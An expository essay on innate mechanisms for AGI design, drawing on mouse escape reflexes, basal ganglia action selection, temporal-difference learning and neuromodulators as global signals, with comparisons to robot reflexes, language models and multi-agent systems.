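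Mice that had already run from three of these displays in the 12 minutes before training learned much less, and still escaped in 13 of 18 trials afterwards. Mederos and colleagues found that mice with access to a shelter often kept running to it for several sessions, so the experimenters used a barrier to make them stay and learn faster. This may be because a mouse that always runs away rarely finds out that nothing would have happened if it had stayed. A robot could have the same problem if its safety reflex cut short every situation it might have learned from.

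This learning does not erase the reflex. When Mederos and colleagues silenced the higher visual areas during training, the mice failed to learn and kept escaping. Silencing the same areas after training made no difference, so the memory had to be stored elsewhere. The researchers traced it to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small inhibitory region outside the cortex that can suppress activity in the colliculus. Switching off that region made trained mice run from the disc again, but they ignored it as soon as the region was working normally. The cortex is needed to train the inhibitory cells, which then suppress an intact escape circuit.

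Ordinary experience affects the reflex too. Lenzi and colleagues found that mice living in groups escaped in only 58% of trials, even without training. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested mice of different ages. At 16 days, shortly after their eyes opened, only 1 of 12 mice escaped. The escape rate was 18% at 21 days and 66% at 28 days, then settled at around half. Mice that spent the fourth week of life in darkness escaped only 22% of the time, compared with 54% for mice kept in similar boxes with normal lighting.

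These results complicate the word "innate", but I don't think they overturn it.

An innate mechanism can start working some time after birth, and the mice raised in darkness still reacted to the disc. They froze more often than the others, so the lack of visual experience seems to have changed which of two built-in responses they used. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes describes a similar adjustment in the colliculus, which keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned and can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses. He guesses that this might involve about eight adjustable numbers, which would make it closer to calibrating an instrument than to learning from scratch.

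### Why a reflex may need its own senses

Mice have a visual system in the brainstem as well as a visual cortex. The neuroscientist David Linden used the brain's duplicate sensory systems as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees and says he would put two sensory systems in an AGI.

His argument starts from the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. As a young mouse looks around, its cortex picks out recurring patterns, and some group of cells may come to respond to birds. Which cells these are depends on the initial connections and what the mouse happened to see. Some mice may have no such group. The genome therefore can't specify a connection from the "bird" cells to the escape circuit, because those cells can't be identified in advance. But it can specify a cruder detector, made of cells that do the same job in every mouse, and connect it to the escape circuit.

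Other senses show the same arrangement. Taste signals reach both the cortex and a processing area in the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns from scratch, and to the lateral horn. The escape experiments also fit Byrnes's argument, since mice can flee without using their higher visual areas, but they don't show that his explanation is right. Evolution might have kept the short path just because it is fast.

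The argument also allows for a learned connection between the cortex and a reflex. If the innate detector makes a mouse run, cortical cells that were active just beforehand could gradually become able to trigger running themselves. Innate drives may become attached to learned concepts in a similar way. But the innate detector has to come first, because it provides the signal from which the mouse learns when to run.

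Unlike evolution, engineers can examine a learner after training. Suppose they want a household robot to pull its hand back from flames, and its neural network has already learned to recognise ordinary objects. They could show the network thousands of pictures with and without flames, record its internal activity, and train a small classifier to detect flames from that activity. Then they could connect the classifier to a routine that withdraws the hand. This would be even easier with Monty, because a programmer could refer to each object by its name from training. If the engineers then copied the finished network into every robot, the same units would play the same role in each one.

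So machines don't strictly need two sensory systems. The argument for them still holds at the start of learning, when the network contains nothing useful to examine. It also applies to some extent if the network keeps learning after the engineers attach the classifier, because the activity that used to indicate flames may change and the reflex could stop working without anyone noticing. Byrnes warns that the concepts in a large learned model can be hard for a programmer to find and refer to, and "someone is about to get hurt" would be much harder to identify than "fire".

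Separate detectors are also useful because a reflex that relies on the main network will fail whenever that network fails to recognise the danger, while a temperature sensor in the robot's fingertip would still work.

### What newborns show

Human newborns may also have innate detectors. In 1991, the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a mechanism below the cortex directs newborns' attention to patterns arranged roughly like a face, while a separate system in the cortex learns about faces from experience. In the experiments behind this proposal, newborns turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one. The innate detector could be very crude, perhaps responding to dark patches in about the right places for eyes and a mouth, and still give the cortex plenty of faces to learn from.

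Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex gains control of movement late, which supports part of this account. If the cortex isn't yet controlling a newborn's eyes and head, something else must be turning them towards the face. According to Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Blumberg and Adolph also argue that people studying early childhood have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. But late control of movement doesn't show that the cortex begins without useful knowledge, because it might process what a baby sees or hears before it can control the baby's response.

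Learning in the womb could explain some of the evidence more easily than the rest. A fetus can hear its mother's voice, so a newborn's interest in speech doesn't require an innate speech detector. The preference for face-like patterns is harder to explain by earlier learning, because a fetus never sees a face. But some psychologists think newborns prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half, and faces fit that description, so the preference would be innate without being a face detector.

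The dispute over newborn tongue imitation raises a similar doubt, since babies may be reacting to something much simpler than the adult's gesture. Yilmaz and Meister could test what mice were reacting to by changing the disc's colour, direction and speed, and later researchers could silence parts of a mouse's brain. Researchers can also vary what they show babies, but they can't switch off a baby's cortex, so the evidence for innate detectors is much stronger in mice than in people.

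### Reflexes in current robots

Engineers have long given robots reflexes. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built whole robots from layers of simple, reflex-like controllers, a design called subsumption architecture. A typical industrial arm today has fixed limits on how far and how fast each joint can move, and a separate emergency-stop circuit halts the arm whatever the main program is doing. Some arms also react to unexpected contact. The research arm from the German company Franka estimates the outside forces acting on its joints and stops if they exceed a set threshold, entering a state labelled "reflex" mode in its software. Like the mouse's escape circuit, this reflex combines a simple detector, an adjustable threshold and a response that doesn't depend on a learned model of the world.

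Learned controllers have taken over many other reactions that engineers used to program by hand, such as keeping balance, recovering from a stumble and getting up after a fall. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues used simulation to train a neural network that enabled ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to get up after a fall. Developers now use similar methods for humanoid robots. When the robotics company Figure announced its Helix 02 system in January 2026, it said that one neural network for whole-body movement had replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, though the number of lines replaced doesn't show how reliable the new controller is.

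The argument from fatal errors is weaker for machines because they can be trained in simulation. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything, and engineers can then install the trained network in a real robot. The response is then innate to that robot, although nobody wrote it by hand. However, a simulator covers only the dangers its designers included, and it may represent some of those badly.

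Engineers can test a fixed force limit much more thoroughly than everything a large network might do, which is one reason to keep a few hard-coded limits around a learned controller. In a common design for walking robots, the network chooses target angles for the joints, and a short hand-written program turns them into motor commands within fixed limits. Google DeepMind took a similar approach with Gemini Robotics-ER, a model it announced in March 2025 for helping robots understand their surroundings and plan actions. The company said developers could connect it to existing low-level controllers for safety-critical tasks such as avoiding collisions and limiting contact forces.

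Even an emergency stop isn't always simple. An arm bolted to a factory floor can usually brake and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power will fall over, possibly onto someone. It may be safer to stop the robot's task but keep its balance controller running. If that controller is a neural network, the emergency stop then depends on a learned system continuing to work after something else has gone wrong.

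## Choosing one action among many

If a two-legged robot's emergency stop triggers while its balance controller is running, two systems send conflicting commands to the same motors. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this a selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems need the same limited resource at the same time. The resource is usually the body, but it can also be internal, such as attention.

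Their example is a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but can only do one of these at a time. Each action has a salience, a measure of how urgent it is at that moment. The salience of feeding depends on whether food is nearby and how much energy the animal has stored. The animal should switch from feeding to drinking once thirst becomes more urgent than hunger, and even a weak sign of danger should interrupt either. It can only make these comparisons if hunger, thirst and fear are on a common scale. Monty's confidence values don't provide such a scale, because they don't measure urgency.

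Always choosing the action with the highest salience also causes what researchers call dithering, where an animal keeps switching between actions. Suppose an animal is slightly more hungry than thirsty. After a few bites its hunger drops below its thirst, so it walks to the water, takes a few sips and walks back to the food. The usual remedy is persistence, a small boost to the salience of whatever the animal is already doing. Too much persistence is dangerous, because an animal has to be able to stop eating when a predator appears.

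Actions that use different muscles, such as walking and chewing gum, need not compete. But some movements that can be made together still combine badly, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, so something also has to choose the overall aim that the movements serve. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the brain selects at several levels, from aims to movements to muscles. They also suggest that copies of one standard circuit could do this at each level, in which case the selector might itself be a repeated module.

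### The case for a central selector

Modules can settle conflicts by each inhibiting all the others. When one module becomes more active, it suppresses its rivals, which then inhibit it less, until it is the only one still active. With n modules, this takes n(n − 1) connections. A central selector, with one connection from each module and one back to it, takes 2n. Both designs need six connections for three modules, but for 100 modules mutual inhibition needs 9,900 and a central selector needs 200. Adding one more module then takes another 200 connections in the first design and two in the second. Redgrave and colleagues, who credit the comparison to McFarland and to Snaith and Holland, argue that evolution should favour the design with fewer connections because active nerve cells use a lot of energy.

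The figure of 200 leaves out the wiring inside the selector, which still has to compare 100 saliences, but that wiring can be short and doesn't have to link every pair. The argument matters less for software, because a program can find the largest of 100 numbers with 99 comparisons.

Redgrave and colleagues' other argument also applies to machines. If the choice of action emerges from the connections among modules, an engineer who improves one module's vision may accidentally change which action wins. With a separate selector, the engineer can change either the module or the selection without disturbing the other. Redgrave and colleagues think that a lot of selection happens locally throughout the brain, and that a central selector is useful mainly when the competing systems are far apart.

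### How the basal ganglia hold actions back

Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia are the central action selector in vertebrates. The striatum, their main input region, receives signals from almost all of the cortex and, through the thalamus, from the brainstem. Their output cells fire constantly and inhibit parts of the thalamus and brainstem that produce movement. These targets include the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal gray, which start a mouse's escape from a bird. The basal ganglia therefore hold actions back by default and select one by ceasing to inhibit it.

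Three pathways control the output cells:

- **The direct pathway** runs from the striatum straight to the output cells and inhibits them. Because those cells were inhibiting the action, this releases it.
- **The indirect pathway** passes through another region, the globus pallidus, which adds a third inhibitory link. The effect is now reversed, and the action stays blocked.
- **The hyperdirect pathway** skips the striatum. The cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus, which quickly excites the output cells for many actions at once. This can interrupt the current action and prevent a new one from starting too early.

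The direct pathway of the basal ganglia releases an action without producing it. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, compares the pathway to a green traffic light, which lets cars go but doesn't push them.

Experiments support the idea of a brake. When researchers used drugs to free a rat's superior colliculus from this inhibition, the rat could not help turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and, if possible, biting it. It also did not get used to repeated touches. When the inhibition cannot be lifted, animals barely move unless a stimulus is particularly strong. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of the cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, often have trouble starting movements.

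### The Gurney–Prescott–Redgrave model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned this proposal into a mathematical model, in which every action has its own channel through each region of the basal ganglia. The activity a of each unit moves towards its input u at a rate k, according to da/dt = −k(a − u), and the unit produces no output until a passes a threshold. The most important equation gives the input to the output cells that hold back action i:

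uᵢ = 0.9 Σⱼ STNⱼ − D1ᵢ − 0.3 GPᵢ

STNⱼ is the activity of the subthalamic nucleus in channel j, D1ᵢ is the direct pathway's signal for action i, and GPᵢ is the inhibition from the globus pallidus. The sum is the same for every action. When one action becomes more salient, it adds to the sum and strengthens the brake on all the actions, while its own direct-pathway signal releases the brake on it alone. The shared sum replaces the pairwise connections. The globus pallidus also inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which keeps the sum from growing with the number of active channels until every action is blocked.

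In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) used an extended version of the model to control a wheeled robot 6 centimetres across. The task was based on hungry rats, which at first stay near the walls of an unfamiliar arena and later carry food back to a nest. Small cylinders represented food, and the robot had five actions to choose from: looking for a cylinder, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall and putting a cylinder down. Simulated fear fell with time in the arena, while simulated hunger rose until the robot delivered a cylinder.

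The salience of each action was a weighted sum. The salience of looking for a cylinder was 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × C − 0.12 × G, where C is +1 if the robot detects a cylinder nearby and −1 if it doesn't, and G is +1 if it detects an object in its gripper and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the robot is beside a wall with an empty gripper and no cylinder nearby. With fear at 1 and hunger at 0, looking for a cylinder scores 0.18 and following the wall scores 0.44. With fear at 0.2 and hunger at 0.8, the scores are 0.59 and 0.27, so the robot leaves the wall to look for food.

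In five trials of five minutes each, the model fully released one action and held back the rest in 84.4% of selections. It released actions only partially in 9.7% and selected nothing in 5.9%. On about 10% of time steps, the robot continued an action even though another had become more salient. It usually completed the whole foraging sequence, from finding a cylinder to dropping it in the nest.

The experimenters then added 0.4 to every salience and ran five two-minute trials, in which the robot never completed a foraging sequence. When it backed away from a cylinder to make room for its arm, the cylinder went out of sensor range, and the robot started searching again instead of finishing the grasp. Prescott and colleagues see a resemblance to animals in conflict situations, which might support the model as biology, though the same behaviour would be a fault in a household robot. The increase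 would not have affected a rule that simply picked the highest salience, because adding the same amount to every salience does not change which one is highest.

Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, compared the model with that simpler rule, winner-takes-all. Their Lego robot had to "eat" on dark floor tiles and "digest" on bright ones, and its simulated energy would run out in under nine minutes if it did neither. It survived for more than an hour in every run under either selector. But with the basal ganglia model it stayed longer at each resource, and its store of undigested food was more than 95% full for 25% of the time, compared with less than 13% of the time under winner-takes-all. When the experimenters added grooming, which did nothing for survival, the winner-takes-all robot sometimes alternated rapidly between grooming and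 eating, which the basal ganglia model avoided with suitable settings.

The comparison is better evidence for persistence than for the anatomy of the basal ganglia, because the winner-takes-all robot had no persistence signal. Girard and colleagues acknowledge that a simple feedback loop could supply one, though they think the loop would need a control to stop an action from reinforcing itself indefinitely. In both robots, people also set by hand the weights that turned hunger, fear and sensor readings into saliences. The experiments therefore show that the circuit can select sensibly when the saliences are right, but they don't show where the right saliences come from.

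### One winner or many adjustments?

Some neuroscientists doubt that the basal ganglia select a single action. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience favours the view that they continuously adjust many movements in parallel, and that circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord make the final selection. One reason is that direct and indirect cells for the same action are often active together, so the striatum seems to send signals both for and against it. Another is that the output cells' activity varies smoothly with the positions of particular muscles. A rat has roughly 30,000 of these output cells on each side of its brain, far fewer than the 2.8 million cells in the striatum but plenty to adjust several hundred muscles separately.

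Evidence from brain damage also fits poorly with the single-winner account. Several studies found that damage to the basal ganglia impaired control of movements already under way but not the ability to start them. The chapter attributes some patients' difficulty in starting movements to an imbalance in which "no" signals outweigh "go" signals. Damage that removes both kinds of signal would not have that effect.

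Since 1999, researchers have also found cells in the globus pallidus that send inhibition back to the striatum, so the signals for and against an action can interact before the output cells respond. In the chapter's simulation of this circuit, the decision takes longer when these signals are nearly equal, as it does in people and animals.

The graded account still has a central structure that weighs the case for each action, so it is compatible with premise 3, that a system of parallel modules needs a separate mechanism for action selection. But it suggests that engineers would be copying the wrong thing if they built a switch that permitted only one action at a time. The chapter also suggests that the regions of the basal ganglia concerned with goals make more all-or-nothing selections than those concerned with muscles.

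### Learning which action to release

The standard account of how the selector learns comes from reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from its current situation, s, with later rewards counting for less. It then acts, receives a reward r (which may be zero or negative) and finds itself in a new situation, s′. The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things went than it expected:

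δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected.

In an actor–critic design, two learners use this error. The critic learns V, and the actor learns which action to take. If δ is positive, the critic raises its estimate for the situation and the actor strengthens its preference for the action it just took. If δ is negative, the critic lowers its estimate and the actor weakens that preference.

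Suppose a robot has to carry a full mug of coffee. One of its modules sends a goal state for gripping the rim, with confidence 0.9, and another sends one for gripping the handle, with confidence 0.6. The actor uses these confidences as its initial preferences and always picks the goal state with the higher preference. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, and spilling it earns −1. The critic starts at V = 0. Each trial ends after one action, so V(s′) = 0. The actor and critic both change their numbers by half of δ.

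| Trial | Grip | Outcome | r | δ | V afterwards | Rim preference | Handle preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rim | Spill | −1 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Handle | Delivery | 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| 3 | Handle | Delivery | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.73 |
| 4 | Handle | Delivery | 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 1.91 |
| 5 | Handle | Mug slips back onto the counter | 0 | −0.81 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.51 |

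The error shrinks over trials 2 to 4 because the critic's prediction gets closer to the actual reward. On trial 5, the missing reward produces a negative error, but the handle remains the preferred grip. A practical learner would also need to try the less favoured action occasionally. If the rim grip had happened to work on the first trial, this robot would have kept using it until it spilled the coffee often enough to change the ranking.

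The term γV(s′) lets the learner value events that come before a reward. Suppose that after trial 4 the robot starts watching the coffee machine fill the mug, a situation the critic still values at 0. When the mug is full, the robot enters a situation worth 0.81. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, even though nobody has rewarded the robot yet. Over many trials, the positive error moves back to the earliest reliable sign that coffee is on the way.

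Dopamine cells in monkeys behave in much the same way. They fire a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. After training, the burst comes at the light or sound that predicts the juice, and if the juice then fails to appear, the cells fire less than usual. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matches temporal-difference error. According to *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, a burst of dopamine strengthens the active inputs to the direct pathway and weakens those to the indirect pathway, while a dip does the reverse. The animal therefore becomes more likely to repeat what it did just before the burst.

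Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2013 by stimulating rats' dopamine cells as an expected reward arrived. Rats normally ignore a new cue when another cue already predicts the reward, but these rats learned about it.

One difficulty with this account is timing. Redgrave and colleagues note that dopamine bursts begin 50 to 100 milliseconds after an event, usually before the animal has moved its eyes to look at it, and that new events can trigger them even without a reward. They suggest that the bursts may also help the animal interrupt what it is doing and turn towards the event. Girard and colleagues report that some researchers think models of this type conflict with the known anatomy. Even so, Granger, Bowen and colleagues, who argue in *Elemental Cognitive Acts, and Their Architecture* that brain circuits generally do not resemble artificial neural networks,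 make an exception for temporal-difference learning as a model of some mechanisms in the basal ganglia.

### What is innate in the selector

If the striatum learns from scratch, as Byrnes proposes in *Two subsystems*, then in a newborn animal it does not yet favor useful actions over others. The innate parts are the wiring plan, the rule for changing connections, and the signal that indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected.

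The brake probably doesn't need to be learned, because the output cells fire even without input from the striatum. So the basal ganglia seem to combine an innate brake with learned control over when to release it. A lamprey, a jawless fish with very little cortex, has essentially the same basal ganglia structures as a mouse or a monkey, which suggests that the wiring is very old. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience also cites studies in which animals without a neocortex kept remarkably good control of their movements. This gives some support to premise 3, because it suggests the selector is not merely a by-product of what cortical columns do.

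Redgrave and colleagues give evolution a larger role than Byrnes does. They think evolution has shaped the relative strength of the selector's inputs in each species, and learning then adjusts those strengths in each animal. That would explain why a faint sign of danger can interrupt a meal. Byrnes can explain the same behaviour by placing the innate priority in the brainstem. The mouse's escape circuit launches an escape the first time the animal sees a looming disc, but we can't tell from escape experiments alone whether the striatum had an innate preference for fleeing.

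On either account, engineers building an action-selection mechanism for an AGI would need to provide only a place where the modules' goal states meet, a rule for settling conflicts and a learning signal. They would not need to list which action should win in every situation.

### Fixed priorities

In Brooks's subsumption architecture, engineers set the priorities themselves. Each layer of the controller connects sensors to motors and produces one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering or exploring. A higher layer can replace a lower layer's output with its own, but not the reverse. The robot can react quickly, and it needs no common scale of salience because the order of the layers settles every conflict.

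A fixed priority order works well for an emergency stop, which should override everything else, but badly for feeding and drinking. If feeding always outranks drinking, an animal with unlimited food will die of thirst, and reversing the order would make an animal with unlimited water starve. Engineers can add conditions, such as switching off the feeding layer when the stomach is full, but each condition makes the layers themselves do part of the selecting. Five actions can be ranked in 120 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, and the designer must find one ranking that suits every situation. Redgrave and colleagues report that choosing the order becomes harder as the system grows, and that adult vertebrates seem to select more flexibly than a strict hierarchy would allow.

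### Selection inside a single network

Many current AI systems have neither fixed layers nor a separate selector. A language model, for example, gives a score zᵢ to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three options score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then picks an option at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. Because the probabilities share a denominator, raising one option's score lowers the probability of all the others. The shared total has a similar function in the model of the basal ganglia. In one sense, then, these systems do have a central selector designed by people, but it is a line of mathematics at the end of the network, and everything that determines the scores is learned.

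Continuous movements need a different kind of output. Suppose a robot's training examples include steering left around a chair and steering right around it. A network trained to produce the average of the examples would steer the robot into the chair. This fault is similar to a rejected action affecting the movement of the chosen one. Several recent robot controllers avoid this averaging by learning a distribution over whole movements and drawing one from it, so the robot commits to left or right.

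The robotics company Physical Intelligence took this approach with π0.5, a model it announced in April 2025. The model first writes a short description of the next step, such as picking up a pillow, and then generates about a second of movement at a time. One trained model thus handles two of the levels that Redgrave and colleagues describe, an aim and the movements that serve it. Committing to a second of movement also makes the robot a little more persistent, but it may react late if something changes during that second.

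Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, get much of their persistence from text. The model reads a record of its plan and previous actions before choosing its next action, so an unfinished step keeps influencing its choices without a busy signal. Training doesn't always require a separate critic either. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, it had the model attempt each problem several times and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average instead of a critic's estimate.

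These systems are strong evidence that a machine can choose sensible actions over many steps without a dedicated structure like the basal ganglia. They are weaker evidence against premise 3, because that premise concerns a system of modules that each produce their own goal states. A language model is a single network whose parts learned together to produce one output.

### When several agents work in parallel

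The selection problem returns when developers split a task among several agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), Walden Yan of the AI company Cognition imagined two agents building parts of a simple game about a flying bird. One makes a background in the style of a different game, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it, even though each agent's choices are reasonable in isolation. Yan recommended that most developers use one agent that works through the task in order, which avoids the conflict but means that parts of the task can't be done in parallel.

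Anthropic described another solution the same month. In its research system, a lead agent divides up a question, several other agents search for information in parallel, and the lead agent combines what they find. Anthropic reported that this system did much better than a single agent on the company's own tests. The arrangement suits searching because agents can read different web pages without interfering with each other, whereas agents editing the same program can undo each other's work.

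Parallel parts inside a single model can have a selector too. Many large language models contain groups of smaller networks called experts, along with a router that selects which of them to use for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was based, the router selects 8 of 256 experts, and one more is always active. The experts' outputs are added together, so they don't conflict the way actions competing for one body do, but the router still has to select from many candidates. Engineers set the router's position and the number of experts it can select, and training determined which ones it tends to select. DeepSeek also added a fixed rule that makes overused experts less likely to be selected, since a router without such a rule can end up sending most tokens to a few experts.

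Like the striatum in Byrnes's account, the router has a built-in place in the design and learns its preferences. Anthropic's lead agent needed even less special structure. It was a general-purpose language model like the agents it directed, but it had different instructions and the authority to assign work.

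## Global signals that work like emotions

An action selector decides which module controls a robot's body, but it doesn't change how the other modules work, and sometimes they need to work differently. If a household robot detects smoke, its recognition modules should answer on less evidence, its planning modules should drop anything that takes an hour, and all of them should learn as much as possible from the next few minutes. Premise 4 is that changes like these require global signals, each a single value broadcast to many modules at once.

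Global signals are most clearly needed when no single module has the relevant information. Each module uses only a little of the battery's charge, so none can detect from its own activity that the whole robot is running low. Detecting novelty poses the same problem. Suppose that in familiar surroundings each of 100 modules makes a wrong prediction 5% of the time, independently of the others. One wrong prediction is weak evidence that the surroundings have changed, but if 40 modules are wrong at once, the surroundings have almost certainly changed. Only a mechanism that counts the errors can detect this, and it must then alert the 60 modules whose predictions were correct.

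In the theory of emotion proposed by the psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), the mind's semi-independent modules exchange detailed messages. A much simpler signal can also spread through the whole system and put it into one of a few modes, which correspond to happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust. This signal works quickly because the modules don't have to interpret it. Monty's modules exchange only detailed messages.

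### Emotion as an interrupt

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had given an earlier account in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs had no emotions and seemed to pursue one goal at a time, whereas people nearly always have several. Simon thought that having several goals did not in itself require emotion, because a system can put its goals in a queue and start each one when the last is finished or its result is good enough.

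A queue fails when a goal can't wait, as when a fox appears while an animal is drinking. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, in which some processes constantly watch for urgent conditions and can make the system set aside its current program. These conditions include loud noises and other sudden events, bodily needs, and memories that arouse anxiety. He suggested that drives such as hunger and thirst grow with the hours since the animal last ate or drank, and interrupt once they pass a threshold.

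Simon identified emotion with this interrupt mechanism. He argued that interruptions are mostly useful but become harmful when an intense stimulus lasts too long, because it keeps interrupting the response it triggered. A robot would have this fault if its smoke alarm restarted its evacuation plan every second.

In Simon's theory, the watching processes, some thresholds and the ability to suspend a program are built in, and much of the rest can be learned. A trained soldier's reaction to approaching aircraft, for example, is a long, learned sequence of actions. Through learning, stimuli can also gain or lose the power to interrupt. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one can talk and balance at the same time, with less emotion. Simon thought that other people arouse so much emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable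 part of a person's surroundings.

He assumed, however, that the brain does only a few things at a time under one controlling program, so an interrupt has to reach only one place. He doubted that a highly parallel system would behave coherently without a coordinator. If two components use each other's results, each needs a way to tell how recent those results are, and the more often they interact, the more precise their timing must be. A machine made of hundreds of modules would have this problem on a large scale, and an interrupt would have to reach all of them.

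Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, violating one motive, or triggering a "motive-generator" that creates a new one, can disturb the processes that serve other motives. If a robot is carrying coffee when a child crawls towards the stairs, its new motive to protect the child disturbs the coffee task even while the robot is still holding the mug.

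On this view, engineers would build in motives, motive-generators and some way for one motive to disrupt another, and states resembling emotions would follow without an added emotion component. In a 1990 online discussion, Sloman agreed with a suggestion that emotions might emerge from whatever behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world. This counts against building a separate emotion module, but not against premise 4, because a new motive can't disturb processes throughout the system unless something carries its influence to them.

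### Emotion as a change of settings

An interrupt changes what a system is doing. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist, proposed in 2002 that global signals in the brain also change how it learns and chooses. Learning algorithms have settings that engineers usually tune by hand for each task, and nobody does this for an animal. Doya suggested that neuromodulators do it instead. Small groups of cells, mostly in or near the brainstem, release these chemicals through fibres that reach much of the brain. He matched four of them to quantities in reinforcement learning:

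| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Strengthens whatever the animal has just done |
| Serotonin | Discount, γ | Later rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices follow estimated values more closely |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Recent experience counts for more |

A higher learning rate lets a learner adapt faster but makes its estimates less stable. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from Doya's online textbook at OIST, gives a rule for setting it: to average over about N past experiences, use a learning rate of about 1/N. At 0.01, a learner averages over roughly its last 100 experiences, which is sensible in a stable world but makes it slow to adapt after a sudden change.

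Inverse temperature controls how random the choices are. It enters the softmax formula as a multiplier on each action's estimated value, Q:

pᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

Suppose two actions have estimated values of 1.0 and 0.8. The system picks the first 55% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 20. The higher setting yields more reward as long as the estimates are right. But if the second action has recently become the better one, a system at β = 20 tries it only about once in 55 choices and may take a long time to detect the change. Lowering β makes the system explore the second action more often.

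Changing the discount factor γ can reverse a choice. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 now if γ is 0.9, and 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.0 if γ is 0.99. A system choosing between that reward and an immediate reward of 4 would take the 4 when γ is 0.9 and wait for the 10 when γ is 0.99. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.912, so a small increase from 0.9 is enough. The drawback of a high γ is that predictions reach further ahead and take longer to learn.

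A change in the discount should reach all the modules together. Suppose a robot's recharging module uses a discount of 0.9 and its cleaning module uses 0.99. If each module predicts a reward of 10 in ten steps, recharging scores 3.5 and cleaning scores 9.0. The action selector would favour cleaning only because the two modules had different discounts.

### How well Doya's mapping has held up

The match between dopamine and reward prediction error has the most support, but dopamine also has other effects. For example, *Beyond reward learning deficits* reports that drugs that raised or lowered dopamine activity in mice changed how random their choices were, an effect that Doya's scheme assigns to noradrenaline.

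Cells that release serotonin fire more while rats wait for food or water, and stimulating them makes mice wait longer. This would fit the idea that serotonin raises the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. But Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) report in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* that stimulation had the most effect when a reward was likely but its timing was uncertain, which a higher discount factor alone couldn't easily explain. They could reproduce the results by assuming that stimulation made mice overestimate the chance that a reward was coming.

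The effect also depended on where serotonin acted. Stimulating the fibres that reach the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, promoted waiting nearly as well as stimulating the cells themselves. Stimulating those in the medial prefrontal cortex prolonged waiting only when the timing was uncertain, and stimulating those in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, had no effect on waiting. These differences are hard to reconcile with serotonin carrying a single value that has the same effect everywhere.

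*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 drug studies in healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin made people discount delayed rewards less, as Doya predicted. The effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.67). Raising dopamine reduced discounting by only 0.08 standard deviations. Raising serotonin also improved learning from punishment, which better fits the rival theory, proposed in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002), that serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent.

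The evidence on noradrenaline is mixed. In *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* (O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues, 2025), 19 people with Parkinson's disease took a single dose of atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, on one occasion and a placebo on another. When they were learning to win money, the drug raised their estimated inverse temperature from 2.66 to 8.69. With options worth 1.0 and 0.8, that would mean picking the better one 85% of the time instead of 63%. The drug had no clear effect on learning rate. Both results are what Doya would predict.

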